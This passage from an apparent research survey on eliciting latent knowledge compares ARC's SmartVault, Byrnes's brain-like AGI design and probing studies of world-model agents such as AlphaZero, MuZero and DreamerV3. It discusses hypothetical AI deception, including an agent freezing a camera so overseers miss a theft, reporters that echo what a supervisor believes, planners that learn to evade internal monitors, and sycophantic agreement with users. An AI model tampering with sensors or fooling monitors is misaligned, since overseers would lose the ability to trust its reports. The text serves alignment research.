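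The main measure in *MechELK* (2026), an interpretability framework tested on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, has the same limit. This measure, "elicitation accuracy", is the share of questions on which the recovered answer matches the true one. The test sets include 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, along with quirky models. A model may well answer those 817 questions wrongly, but people wrote them and know the answers.

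### Describing a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tries to change what the model learns from flawed feedback instead of reading its activations. Each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator, such as how biased or easily persuaded the evaluator is. After training, developers describe a better evaluator than any described in training, hoping the model will behave as that evaluator would want. Harris and colleagues present this as a way to draw on the model's latent knowledge of an ideal evaluator.

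In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on political articles written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When each training prompt named the correct perspective and the test prompts named "UNBIASED", 64.8% of the model's responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model, which never saw the biased articles, reached 82.0%. The labels therefore prevented some of the damage from biased training, but the model was still less even-handed than before it. The automatic grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, and Harris and colleagues treat the result only as an indication.

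The other experiment is closer to ELK because its questions have true answers. A model sees a one-digit sum with a user's proposed answer and judges whether it is right. The label gives the evaluator's suggestibility s. If the user is wrong, the basic reward is

1 for saying so, and s for agreeing with the user.

During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. After training, the label described an evaluator with s = 0, who can't be persuaded at all. The model then agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average across nine training runs, compared with 47.9% without labels. In six of the runs the model learned to follow the label, but in the other three it kept agreeing with the user much as the original model had.

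The s = 0 label was new but required no new behaviour. Correcting the user earns more reward than agreeing whenever s is below 1, so training rewarded honest answers under every label from 0.5 up to but not including 1. In the hard case, no evaluator in training could have rewarded the right answer, because none knew it. A model might respond to the description of an ideal evaluator by reporting what it knows, or by simulating the best-informed person it can imagine. Testing on one-digit sums can't distinguish these two responses, because even a poorly informed person knows the answer.

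## How the parts of the problem map onto brain-like AGI

Brain-like AGI resembles ARC's agent more closely than a language model does, because a language model has no separate predictor for a reporter to read and no separate planner to restrain. The term comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, and refers to a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning algorithms resemble those the human brain uses during a lifetime. His 15-post series, "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", describes how such an AI would form plans and motives. The announcement of the last post, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, compares the design to actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which an actor proposes what to do, a critic estimates how well it will turn out, and a learned model of the world supplies the predictions.

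Byrnes presents this as his current view of the brain, not as a consensus among neuroscientists, and he has withdrawn a passage on the brain circuits involved because it was wrong. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls his work a "remarkable synthesis", but its author had proposed a related theory in 2016 and isn't a neutral judge. For ELK, the anatomy matters less than the design, because somebody could build an AI this way even if the brain works differently.

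### One plan, from proposal to action

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which doesn't. Learning from scratch means starting out random or empty. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes and contains the innate drives.

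This division creates a problem of communication. The cortex builds its world model during life, so the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent candy or a gym. But the Steering Subsystem has to judge plans about such things. In Byrnes's model, learned predictors called Thought Assessors connect the two. Take the plan "I'll go to the gym so that I can get ripped":

1. The Thought Generator, which contains the world model, produces the plan as a single thought. What the person perceives and believes limits the options. Someone at a desk in Boston can't normally think that they are scuba-diving off Madagascar.
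2. The Thought Assessors, of which there may be hundreds or thousands, read the thought. Each predicts one signal that the Steering Subsystem will produce, such as a release of the stress hormone cortisol. Together their predictions form a "scorecard".
3. The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with direct information about pain, hunger and so on, and calculates how good the thought is. The prospect of getting ripped counts in the plan's favour and may outweigh the unpleasantness of exercise.
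4. If the value is high, the thought persists, starts to control the muscles and calls up further thoughts. If it is very low, the thought disappears and the Thought Generator tries another one, such as going to a café.
5. The Steering Subsystem's signals train both learned parts. The Assessors get better at predicting the signals, and the Thought Generator gets better at producing thoughts of high value. The Thought Generator also learns by predicting what the senses will report.

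Byrnes thinks the brain must compare complicated plans one after another, because two plans would need different activity in the same neurons. Similarly, neural recordings suggest that rats at a fork in a maze imagine one route and then the other.

He also thinks the part that proposes plans and the part that scores them need separate training signals. If the first part could adjust the second, every plan would soon get the highest possible score.

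### The parts side by side

| ARC's SmartVault | Closest part of Byrnes's model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | The world model inside the Thought Generator | The same component also selects actions |
| Latent state | Neural activity that makes up the current thought | It covers mainly what the agent is thinking about |
| Planner | The Thought Generator proposes, and the Steering Subsystem keeps or rejects | It tries learned proposals in sequence, not every possible plan |
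| Human rating | The value calculated by the Steering Subsystem | Innate circuits calculate it |
| Model that predicts the rating | The Thought Assessor for value | It reads the thought itself, not a video |
| Reporter | The other Thought Assessors | Each predicts one fixed signal and can't take questions |

Byrnes doesn't draw up this comparison, so the matches in the table are inferences from the two descriptions.

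The fit looks natural because the agent in the original problem and a brain-like AGI both learn a model of the world from experience and choose plans for their predicted consequences. In both, knowledge can also influence a decision without anyone putting it into words. In Byrnes's example, some pattern of activity in the world model represents kittens shivering in cold rain, and an Assessor that predicts crying can learn to respond to that pattern directly.

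This last feature distinguishes brain-like AGI from a language model, whose training text already contains people's words for most of what the model represents. Because it is trained to reproduce human writing, a language model also imitates the combined output of a person's Thought Generator, Assessors and Steering Subsystem, so it has no particular reason to keep the three separate. Byrnes still expects a brain-like AGI to hear a great deal of human language, and to learn many human concepts in order to understand it.

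### Where the parts don't line up

ARC's predictor takes a complete action sequence and predicts what will follow. In Byrnes's model, a thought includes both the action and its expected result. Prediction limits which thoughts the agent can have, and reward influences which of those thoughts it does have.

As a result, reward helps determine what a reporter would find in the agent's latent state. The SmartVault's predictor isn't rewarded for getting a plan chosen. If freezing the camera would let a thief escape, representing the escape would help the predictor accurately predict events behind the camera. A brain-like AGI could think "freeze the camera, and the picture will stay clean" without going on to consider the thief. Even if every part of that thought were accurate, a perfect translation of it would leave out the most important fact, which is that the thief escapes.

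The agent might still know about the thief, in the sense that it would immediately foresee the escape if it thought about it. A reporter would then have to make the agent think about the thief as well as read its latent state. The agent would perceive the question, which could change its next thought, whereas ARC's reporter can query the predictor without affecting its forecast. These consequences are inferences from Byrnes's model. They are less worrying if the agent habitually thinks through its plans in detail, as a capable planner would often need to do.

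The human simulator also has to work differently, because ARC's version starts from the predicted video. A brain-like AGI can plan to visit a café without predicting every image it will see, so there may be no complete video for the simulator to use. But an agent that deals with people probably represents what they will see and believe. A reporter could read the variable for "my supervisor will think the diamond is safe" and base its answer on that.

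Such a human simulator would be simpler than ARC's, because the agent already models the supervisor. It may also be harder to detect from the order of computation, because ARC's penalty on late variables relies on the predicted video coming last. A brain-like AGI may choose its plan in order to give the supervisor a certain belief, in which case it represents that belief from the start.

The planners also differ. An agent that thinks one thought at a time considers far fewer plans than a brute-force search does. But its Thought Generator has learned what succeeds, so those few plans may be just as risky.

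### Thought Assessors as reporters

Thought Assessors are the closest match to the reporter, though Byrnes included them for another reason. They read the world model's internal variables, translate them into a standard vocabulary, and learn from corrections that arrive later.

The Steering Subsystem has two ways of producing these corrections. It can override an Assessor with its own calculation, for example when food reaches the tongue. If it has no better information, it can defer to the Assessor and send the prediction back as the correct answer. Byrnes suspects that the brain often mixes the two. In symbols, let c_t be the latent state of the thought at time t, A(c_t) an Assessor's prediction, g_t the Steering Subsystem's own calculation, and w the weight it gives to that calculation. Then

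signal sent back: s_t = w · g_t + (1 − w) · A(c_t)

error of the earlier prediction: s_(t+1) − A(c_t).

The Assessor learns directly from the innate measurement if w is 1, and from its own prediction a moment later if w is 0. Learning from later predictions lets information spread backwards in time, so that the thought of buying candy can predict a sweet taste long before the candy arrives. Byrnes notes that this arrangement is closely related to temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that corrects each estimate using the next one.

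ARC's reporter learns in a similar way, from a judge who can't see the latent state that the reporter reads. An Assessor reads c, while the Steering Subsystem receives only the scorecard and what its own innate circuits can measure. Everything the Assessor has learned ultimately depends on g.

In a human or an animal, g measures bodily states and innate reactions. An Assessor trained on signals from the taste buds will correctly predict sweetness for a diet drink that contains no sugar, because its signal tracks taste, not sugar. Likewise, the Assessor that predicts crying can be right whether the kittens are real or in a film. A direct translator for such a signal would report how the body is about to react, but not whether any kittens are cold.

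This limitation is part of the design. Genes can build a circuit that detects sugar on the tongue or damage to the skin, but not one that checks whether a diamond is in a vault. Thought Assessors show that a learned reader of a world model can be useful, and perhaps that evolution produced one, but not that such a reader can be trained to report accurately on things the source of its training signal can't measure.

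The programmers of a brain-like AGI could choose different signals. Byrnes suggests replacing cortisol and goosebumps with Assessors for safety ("this plan doesn't involve deceiving anyone") and for the task ("this plan will lead to a better solar panel"). He also proposes up to 30,000 Assessors, one for each word in the dictionary, solely to inform the programmers. One might indicate that a thought has something to do with aardvarks, another that it has something to do with zooplankton. He doesn't know how much computation these would need but thinks they might add as little as 1% to the AGI's total. That would fit ARC's requirement that an honest system need about as much computation as the original.

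These dictionary Assessors are the closest thing in Byrnes's proposals to ARC's reporter. They translate latent variables into human words and don't influence which plan the AGI prefers. But they identify only topics, not claims. "Diamond", "camera" and "thief" could all be active whether the vault plans to catch the thief on camera or to freeze the camera and let him leave. Telling these plans apart would require an Assessor for a whole statement, such as "the diamond will still be here tomorrow", and someone would have to supply the correct answers to train it.

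Byrnes suggests letting the AGI watch videos that people have labelled moment by moment. He calls one difficulty with this the **first-person problem**. A video of Alice deceiving Bob can teach an Assessor to recognise deception in others, but the programmers want the AGI to avoid deceiving people itself. An AGI that disliked all deception might try to stop people from ever lying to one another.

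The programmers could instead label the AGI's own actions. Byrnes calls this "scary", partly because the actions may be dangerous and partly because the labels can't distinguish saying something dishonest from being caught saying it. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator, although Byrnes reaches it by asking what the AGI wants. If the labellers notice every lie, an Assessor for dishonesty and an Assessor for getting caught receive identical corrections, and the two differ only when a lie goes unnoticed.

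Byrnes warns against steering the AGI by adding up the Assessors' scores, since an extremely good score on one could then compensate for terrible scores on all the others. He prefers diminishing returns or minimum thresholds, which work more like the veto in the vault than the penalty. Even so, the Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts that score well, so it may learn to evade an Assessor meant to detect tampering, like any system trained against a monitor of its internals. The dictionary Assessors would avoid this pressure as long as nobody used their outputs in training.

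### Finding a concept in the world model

Byrnes refers to ELK when he discusses the world model behind the Assessors. He expects this model to be an enormous, unlabelled learned structure, and worries that the Assessors give only a small and distorted view of it. Ideally, programmers would prove that an AGI was motivated to be honest or helpful, but they would first have to establish what the parts of its world model mean, and Byrnes thinks this is probably impossible. He lists ARC's report as related discussion and doesn't analyse its proposals.

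Byrnes considers one approach that is close to ontology identification. Programmers would take a human-readable reference model, such as Cyc, a large database of hand-written common-sense knowledge, and match its concepts with parts of the AGI's world model. He expects the result to be fuzzy, with gaps on both sides and many concepts corresponding to several others. He sees a faint reason for hope in unsupervised machine translation, in which programs learn to translate between two languages without seeing translated examples. If two structures can be matched by their internal relations alone, the matching parts probably describe the same thing.

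John Wentworth is more optimistic, arguing that many concepts are natural because the same information appears in many places. For example, measurements of light all over a town rise and fall together, and "daytime" is the name for what they have in common. An AI would have good reason to learn the same concept. It might also learn concepts that people lack, but Wentworth expects people to be able to understand them, as someone from a desert can understand snow once they have seen it. If he is right, the direct translator may be fairly simple, and ARC's worst case may be rare. Byrnes replies that an AGI also evaluates futures it might create, where familiar concepts may no longer apply cleanly, so recognising a concept in today's world isn't enough.

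In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes proposes doing without a full translation. Programmers would

1. train the AGI until it understands what people mean by "human flourishing";
2. find the neural activity that represents this concept, for instance by checking what is active when someone in a video uses the words;
3. edit the AGI's value function so that this activity gets a very high value, and perhaps set all other values to zero;
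4. let the AGI judge its plans by how strongly they involve the concept.

Byrnes assumes, as a rough approximation, that the value of a thought is a weighted combination of the values of its parts, so a person who came to love the moon would also like the idea of a moon poster. He calls the plan mediocre and doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

In the second step, the programmers must solve a small version of ELK. Byrnes points out that they might mistakenly find the concept "person saying the words 'human flourishing' in a YouTube video". He would check a candidate concept by studying when its neurons are active and what they connect to. These checks use more than the AGI's behaviour, but Byrnes gives no rule for deciding when a candidate has passed.

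The SmartVault's planner scores only the predicted video. If the programmers found the right concept, a brain-like AGI could instead give a high value to its own representation of the diamond being in the vault. The thought of freezing the camera while the thief carries the diamond away would then score badly because the AGI represents the theft, and nobody would have to ask it a question. If the programmers had picked out "my supervisor believes the diamond is safe" instead, freezing the camera would score well, and the AGI would behave like the SmartVault.

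Byrnes uses similar reasoning to explain why his AGI wouldn't deceive itself. Someone who loves the moon would not protect it from a threat by convincing themselves that it is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge that plan by their present values. A commenter on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* objected that people do this sort of thing all the time, and that anyone who can't tell a genuine smile from a forced one, for example, ends up caring about the shape of people's lips. Byrnes answered that people can value things they can't see, including creatures too far away for any signal to reach them.

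Both points seem right, and ELK depends on the difference between them. People can value the moon without seeing it, but only if they represent it as distinct from the paper circle. ELK concerns cases where the AI already makes this distinction. Byrnes's plan can use the distinction only if the programmers attach the value to the correct concept. The plan also works best if the value function stays as they left it. But in an ordinary brain-like agent, later rewards keep changing what it values, so if tampering once earned a reward, the agent would find the idea of tampering more attractive.

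### Whether the kind of system matters

Christiano and colleagues apply ELK to anything that has acquired useful knowledge through gradient descent, which supports the view that all these differences matter little because any capable agent has latent knowledge. But that scope may not include every possible brain-like AGI, since Byrnes defines the category by its resemblance to the brain's learning algorithms, which may not amount to gradient descent. In a footnote about AI systems that might design other AIs, Christiano and colleagues expect some future methods to look quite different from machine learning, and they leave the alignment of those systems to later researchers.

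Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, even if it was trained without an explicit model. Their proof shows how to recover the predictions from the agent's choices.

Suppose a vault door jams with an unknown probability p each time somebody tries to lock it. Researchers ask the agent to turn on either a red or a green lamp, then try the lock m times. It succeeds if it chose red and the door jams at most k times, or if it chose green and the door jams more than k times. A competent agent picks the color it thinks is more likely to succeed. If the researchers repeat the offer with increasing values of k, the agent switches from green to red when k is near m times its estimate of p, so they can learn that estimate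 without looking inside the agent.

Let n be the greatest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability p̂ is then at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With n at 101 and δ at 0.1, a probability of 50% can be recovered to within about 7 percentage points. For an event with a probability of 1%, the error can be about 1.5 points, more than the probability itself, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen at all. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents needn't learn rare transitions. This is a significant gap for the vault, because the tampering that matters might depend on a rare camera fault.

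Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the average error was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of goals. A second theorem shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about how the environment works.

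Richens and colleagues cite ARC's report when they describe the danger of agents that know more than their supervisors, and say their result points to a solution. That seems too optimistic for ELK. The method recovers probabilities only for states that researchers can already describe, and it assumes that the agent can pursue goals stated in terms of those states, such as keeping the real diamond in the vault. In ARC's hard case, people can't check whether such a goal has been achieved, so they can't easily train or test the agent on it. The theorem also shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows it in any deeper sense.

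The method would also be difficult to apply to a brain-like AGI because the theorem concerns an agent that accepts whatever goal it is given, while the kind of agent Byrnes describes gets its goals from its own value function. If researchers offered it a choice between two lamps, it might choose for reasons of its own. This is an inference about the method, and it doesn't refute the broader idea that competence requires knowledge.

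The original theorem assumes that the agent observes its environment completely, in which case there would be nothing that a camera could miss. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and allows the agent to act at random, provided that δ is below one half. The paper illustrates the loss of precision with an event of probability 0.35, 20 trials and δ at 0.2. The agent's switching point could be 5, 6 or 7, which gives an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35.

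Cifuentes's extension requires the goals to refer to the true state of the world, even though the agent can't see it. This condition matters more for ELK than the size of the error. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing what in the world produces them. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, it has nothing to learn. Cifuentes leaves open which facts can still be recovered from agents whose goals refer only to observations.

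The SmartVault has this kind of goal, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the vault knows where the diamond is. Predicting the footage usually requires that knowledge, though Shimi's lazy predictor is an exception. The requirement comes from how cameras and diamonds work rather than from a general property of agents.

The term "world model" is now too broad to identify which systems fit ELK. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and predictors of both observations and actions, and notes that even a policy for choosing actions can be said to contain an implicit world model. Three things matter for a reporter: whether the model is separate enough from the rest of the agent to read, which facts it has to track, and whether the agent's goals refer to those facts or only to their appearance.

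On the first point, brain-like AGI is a better example of ELK than a language model, but a worse one than the SmartVault because prediction and choice share one component. On the second, it is also a better example than a language model. It would learn from its senses and the effects of its own actions, so it could discover things that nobody had described. The third point depends on the designers. The values of Byrnes's agent can attach directly to what it represents, an option that ARC's agent lacks. Language models have the practical advantage that people can ask them any question in words.

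Nobody can yet check these comparisons on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have built simpler agents that learn a world model from observations and use it to choose actions. Researchers can search those models for facts that the agents' outputs leave out.

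## What has been read out of agents' world models

Researchers have decoded chess concepts, planned routes and physical positions from agents that learned to play games or control machines. Many of these agents learned nothing from human writing, so any human concept in them is probably there because it helps with the task. The information a reporter could read depends first on what training makes the world model predict, which differs between the main designs.

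### Three kinds of world model

The closest real counterpart to ARC's predictor is DreamerV3, an agent that learns to reconstruct what it observes. With x_t for the image at time t and a_t for the action, its main parts, as listed in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), are

memory: h_t = f(h_(t−1), z_(t−1), a_(t−1))

posterior: q(z_t | h_t, x_t), what it infers once it has the image

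prior: p(z_t | h_t), what it expects without the image

picture: p(x_t | h_t, z_t), the image it reconstructs.

Apart from the running memory, this is almost the variational autoencoder in ARC's example. A reporter could read h_t and z_t for the present or for an imagined future. For an imagined future, z_t has to come from the prior.

Unlike the SmartVault, DreamerV3 doesn't produce a list of candidate plans that a reporter could veto. It trains an actor on imagined futures, and once deployed, the actor picks each action directly from the current latent state, according to *VIGOR* (2026). The actor also learns from latent states instead of pixels, so DreamerV3 can imagine a future without decoding it into images. A human simulator could still get its picture, but it would have to run the decoder itself, and a penalty on the reporter's computation time would include that work. Some newer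 versions of Dreamer described in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) have no decoder.

MuZero learns only what it needs to choose good moves. One network turns the observation into a hidden state, a second predicts the reward and the next hidden state after an action, and a third estimates how good a state is and suggests moves. MuZero searches through sequences of actions, as ARC's planner does, but it scores the hidden states directly and never predicts an image. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a model can be bad at reconstructing pixels and still good for making decisions.

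This could leave a reporter with little to read. If MuZero ran the vault and its reward came from people's ratings of the footage, it would have to predict those ratings, which would be equally good for a real diamond and a perfect fake. Shimi's lazy predictor stops tracking the real diamond only when every sensor feed is permanently fake, but MuZero might never learn to track the diamond separately from its picture.

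Joint-embedding models predict observations in a compressed form. An encoder turns each piece of video into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a predictor forecasts the embeddings of missing or future pieces. One such model, V-JEPA 2, learned from over a million hours of internet video and can plan robot movements using an added predictor that takes actions into account. These models deliberately have no pixel decoder, and *Probing the Latent World* (2026) attributes the difficulty of interpreting them to this choice. A human simulator can still work without decoded images, because a predicted embedding summarises what the camera will show. If the embedding encodes that a diamond will be visible, the reporter can work out what a person would conclude.

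| Design | Training target | What a reporter could read | Predicted picture for a human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Images, rewards and its own next latent state | Memory and latent state, present or imagined | Yes, if it runs the decoder |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and moves | Hidden states in the search | No, unless developers add a decoder |
| Joint-embedding models | Embeddings of missing or later observations | Present and predicted embeddings | No, but the predicted embedding may be enough |

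Developers can add a decoder to a model that lacks one. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added one to MuZero for five games, with little overall effect on how well it played. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, the decoder was worst at showing small moving objects. It couldn't show the ball in Breakout even for the current moment, although the agent scored about 359 points, compared with 383 without a decoder.

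An agent can hardly play Breakout without tracking the ball, so the hidden state probably contained information about the ball in a form the decoder hadn't learned to reconstruct. The ball covers few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the reconstruction error. A reconstructed picture is therefore weak evidence about what an agent knows, especially if the object that matters is as small as a diamond. The decoder's training signal also shaped the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show what an ordinary MuZero represents.

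### Early results from chess

The best-known probing study of a game-playing agent is an older one, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021). AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, learned chess by playing against itself. It gets the rules from an exact simulator, so it has no learned predictor. The probes read the network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, which in the vault would be the planner's learned value function and policy.

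McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the value of many chess concepts for each one. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and they wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a side threatens checkmate. They then trained linear probes to recover these values from the network's activations. For a concept with true value c, mean c̄ and probe reading ĉ, the score was

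r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always gives the mean. As controls, they trained probes on the raw board and on random targets.

Many concepts were readable. Probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation reached an r² above 0.75 from the tenth of 20 layers onward, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps. Probes for mate threats improved from layer to layer, which suggests that the network accounts for the opponent's replies before any search begins. Other concepts were easiest to read in an early layer and much harder to read in later ones, so a reporter that read only the last layer would have missed them. Some concepts, mostly about pawns, were barely readable in any layer.

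The probe's largest errors are more interesting for ELK than its successes. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of its errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score, about 15 positions. In 12 of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function ignores such captures because a separate search deals with them, so its scores were misleading labels for these positions. The probe apparently reflected what the network had computed instead of reproducing the error in the labels.

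That is how a direct translator should behave when its labels are wrong, but the test was easy. A linear probe restricted to a small number of activations would have had trouble reproducing Stockfish's rules exactly, whereas a large reporter could learn a labeller's mistakes. Anyone who looks at the board can also see that the queen is in danger. AlphaZero was trained without human games or a human overseer, so it had no ready-made model of what a person would believe that a probe could find by accident.

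McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't tell a concept from a confounder, something else that goes along with it in the data. Testing the probe on new positions doesn't help if the two go together there as well. In the vault, "my supervisor believes the diamond is safe" would be a confounder for "the diamond is safe". McGrath and colleagues also trained a new probe for every stage of AlphaZero's training, so they didn't find out whether an old probe keeps working as the network learns.

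### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Those probes could find only concepts that someone had already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that chess players lacked. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions associated with particular plans, and kept a direction only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system could learn it from examples.

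Four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, with the lines of play it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
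| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, which would make a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster found none of the four solutions for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

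Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. There were few puzzles and no control group, so some of the improvement could be due to easier puzzles in the last round. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied. But their scoring may understate what the players learned, because some mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

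This experiment comes closer to ontology identification than any other in this section, since at least some of the ideas seem to have been new to some of the best players in the world. It supports Wentworth's expectation that people can learn an AI's unfamiliar concepts from examples. But the experiment used only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability, so it doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It also resembles ARC's strategy of educating the overseers more than a reporter, because the grandmasters had to work out the idea themselves.

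Scoring people by their agreement with the AI would be a serious problem in the vault, because an owner who learned to agree with the vault's choices might just have learned to approve of tampering. A grandmaster who agrees with AlphaZero is probably right, since AlphaZero wins its games and other programs can check its moves.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone. The agent had no explicit world model, but its network retained information between steps and ran three rounds of computation before each move.

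For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square, if ever. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square and had just 160 parameters. The probes far outperformed similar ones that used the board itself as input. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the agent was improving its plan.

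Bush and colleagues then changed the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the activations g at selected squares:

g′ = g + w_k,

where w_k is the direction that the probe had learned for outcome k. On the short route they added "never", and at the start of the long route they added the direction that leads into it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long way round.

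| Route altered | Success, by layer | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The agent therefore seems to use what the probes read. Researchers could in principle test a reporter the same way, by editing the variable it reads as the diamond's position and checking whether the planner reacts as if the diamond had moved. This would rule out a variable that the agent ignores, but it might not rule out one that represents "my supervisor believes the diamond is safe", since an agent that wants good ratings has reason to act on that too.

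Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a similar agent without probes. They found 59 channels, or maps of the board inside the network, that directly recorded where the agent and the boxes would go. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by about 58%, compared with 10% for the other 37 channels. The connections between the channels encoded how each move changes a position, which is part of a world model. A reporter that read only the activations would therefore find the plan but not the rules used to make it, which are in the connections.

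The labels for these plan probes came from what the agent later did, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was true. This avoids ARC's problem with fallible labellers, but only for questions about the agent's own future behaviour. A plan probe could be useful if the planner has learned something itself. In the earlier example, where the vault gains control of the camera's software within its five-minute plan and usually tampers later, a probe might reveal the later step. But someone would first have to know what tampering looks like to label it, and nothing is hidden in Sokoban, where the agent and the researchers both see the whole board.

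### When the forecast is wrong

A reporter that vets plans has to read predicted states, which may be much less accurate than the agent's view of the present. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on three simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They call a world model faithful if its latent state preserves the full state of the environment and changes as the environment does. With r for the map from true states to latent states, f for the true dynamics and f̂ for the learned ones, the second condition is

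f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.

To measure this, they let the model predict H steps ahead without new observations, then compared the result with the latent state it infers from what actually happened. A score of 100% means that the two agree. They tested DreamerV3, the joint-embedding model LeWM, and TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards without reconstructing images. These are the scores for the cart and pole after ten steps:

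| Model | Given the exact physical state | Given images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% |

Across the tasks, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards despite poor forecasts. LeWM had the best forecasts here but earned only 151 points from images, compared with 757 from the exact state, because its predictions weren't good enough to plan the whole swing. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may take shortcuts suited to their task, or may hold some of their predictive knowledge in the networks that choose actions and estimate values. In the second case, a reporter attached only to the world model would miss that knowledge.

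They also trained probes to read physical quantities from the latent states. Compared with the errors of a probe trained on shuffled answers, the errors were mostly 0–7% as large for positions and 3–22% as large for velocities. Velocity is a modest example of a hidden fact, because the model has to infer it from several images. Supplying the true velocities greatly improved the forecasts of TD-MPC2 and LeWM but not those of DreamerV3. In another test, they scrambled the exact physical state without losing any information. LeWM's forecasts and control got worse as the scrambling became more complicated, so a model can fail to learn facts that are fully present in its input.

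Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed the most troubling case for a reporter. They used a perfect simulator as the planning model and added noise only to its predicted transitions. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but the agent's performance fell. A direct translator would miss the same errors. It could truthfully report the predictor's forecast that the diamond will stay in the vault, and the owner would approve a bad plan because the forecast was wrong.

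MuZero's forecasts have a similar weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that MuZero's errors grow quickly with the length of the forecast, even for the behaviour it was trained on, and that it predicts values poorly for unfamiliar behaviour. Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's search can compensate for many of these errors, although very large searches made it play worse. A search for unusual ways to defeat a robber would also require the predictor to forecast the results of unfamiliar behaviour.

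Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples from small, predictable environments, so the results don't show that every world model is this unreliable. Their standard is also stricter than ELK requires, because a vault's world model can represent that the diamond is gone without representing the exact speed of everything in the room.

None of the agents in these studies could tamper with its own sensors, and none of the probes learned from a person the agent could fool. These results therefore don't show whether a probe would report the truth or the overseer's belief when the overseer is wrong. Researchers could test this in a simulated vault, where the simulator always records the diamond's location. They could train an agent like DreamerV3 there, train a reporter on the judgements of people who see only the camera images, and then score the reporter on episodes in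 which the agent has frozen the camera.

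## How a changing world model breaks a reporter

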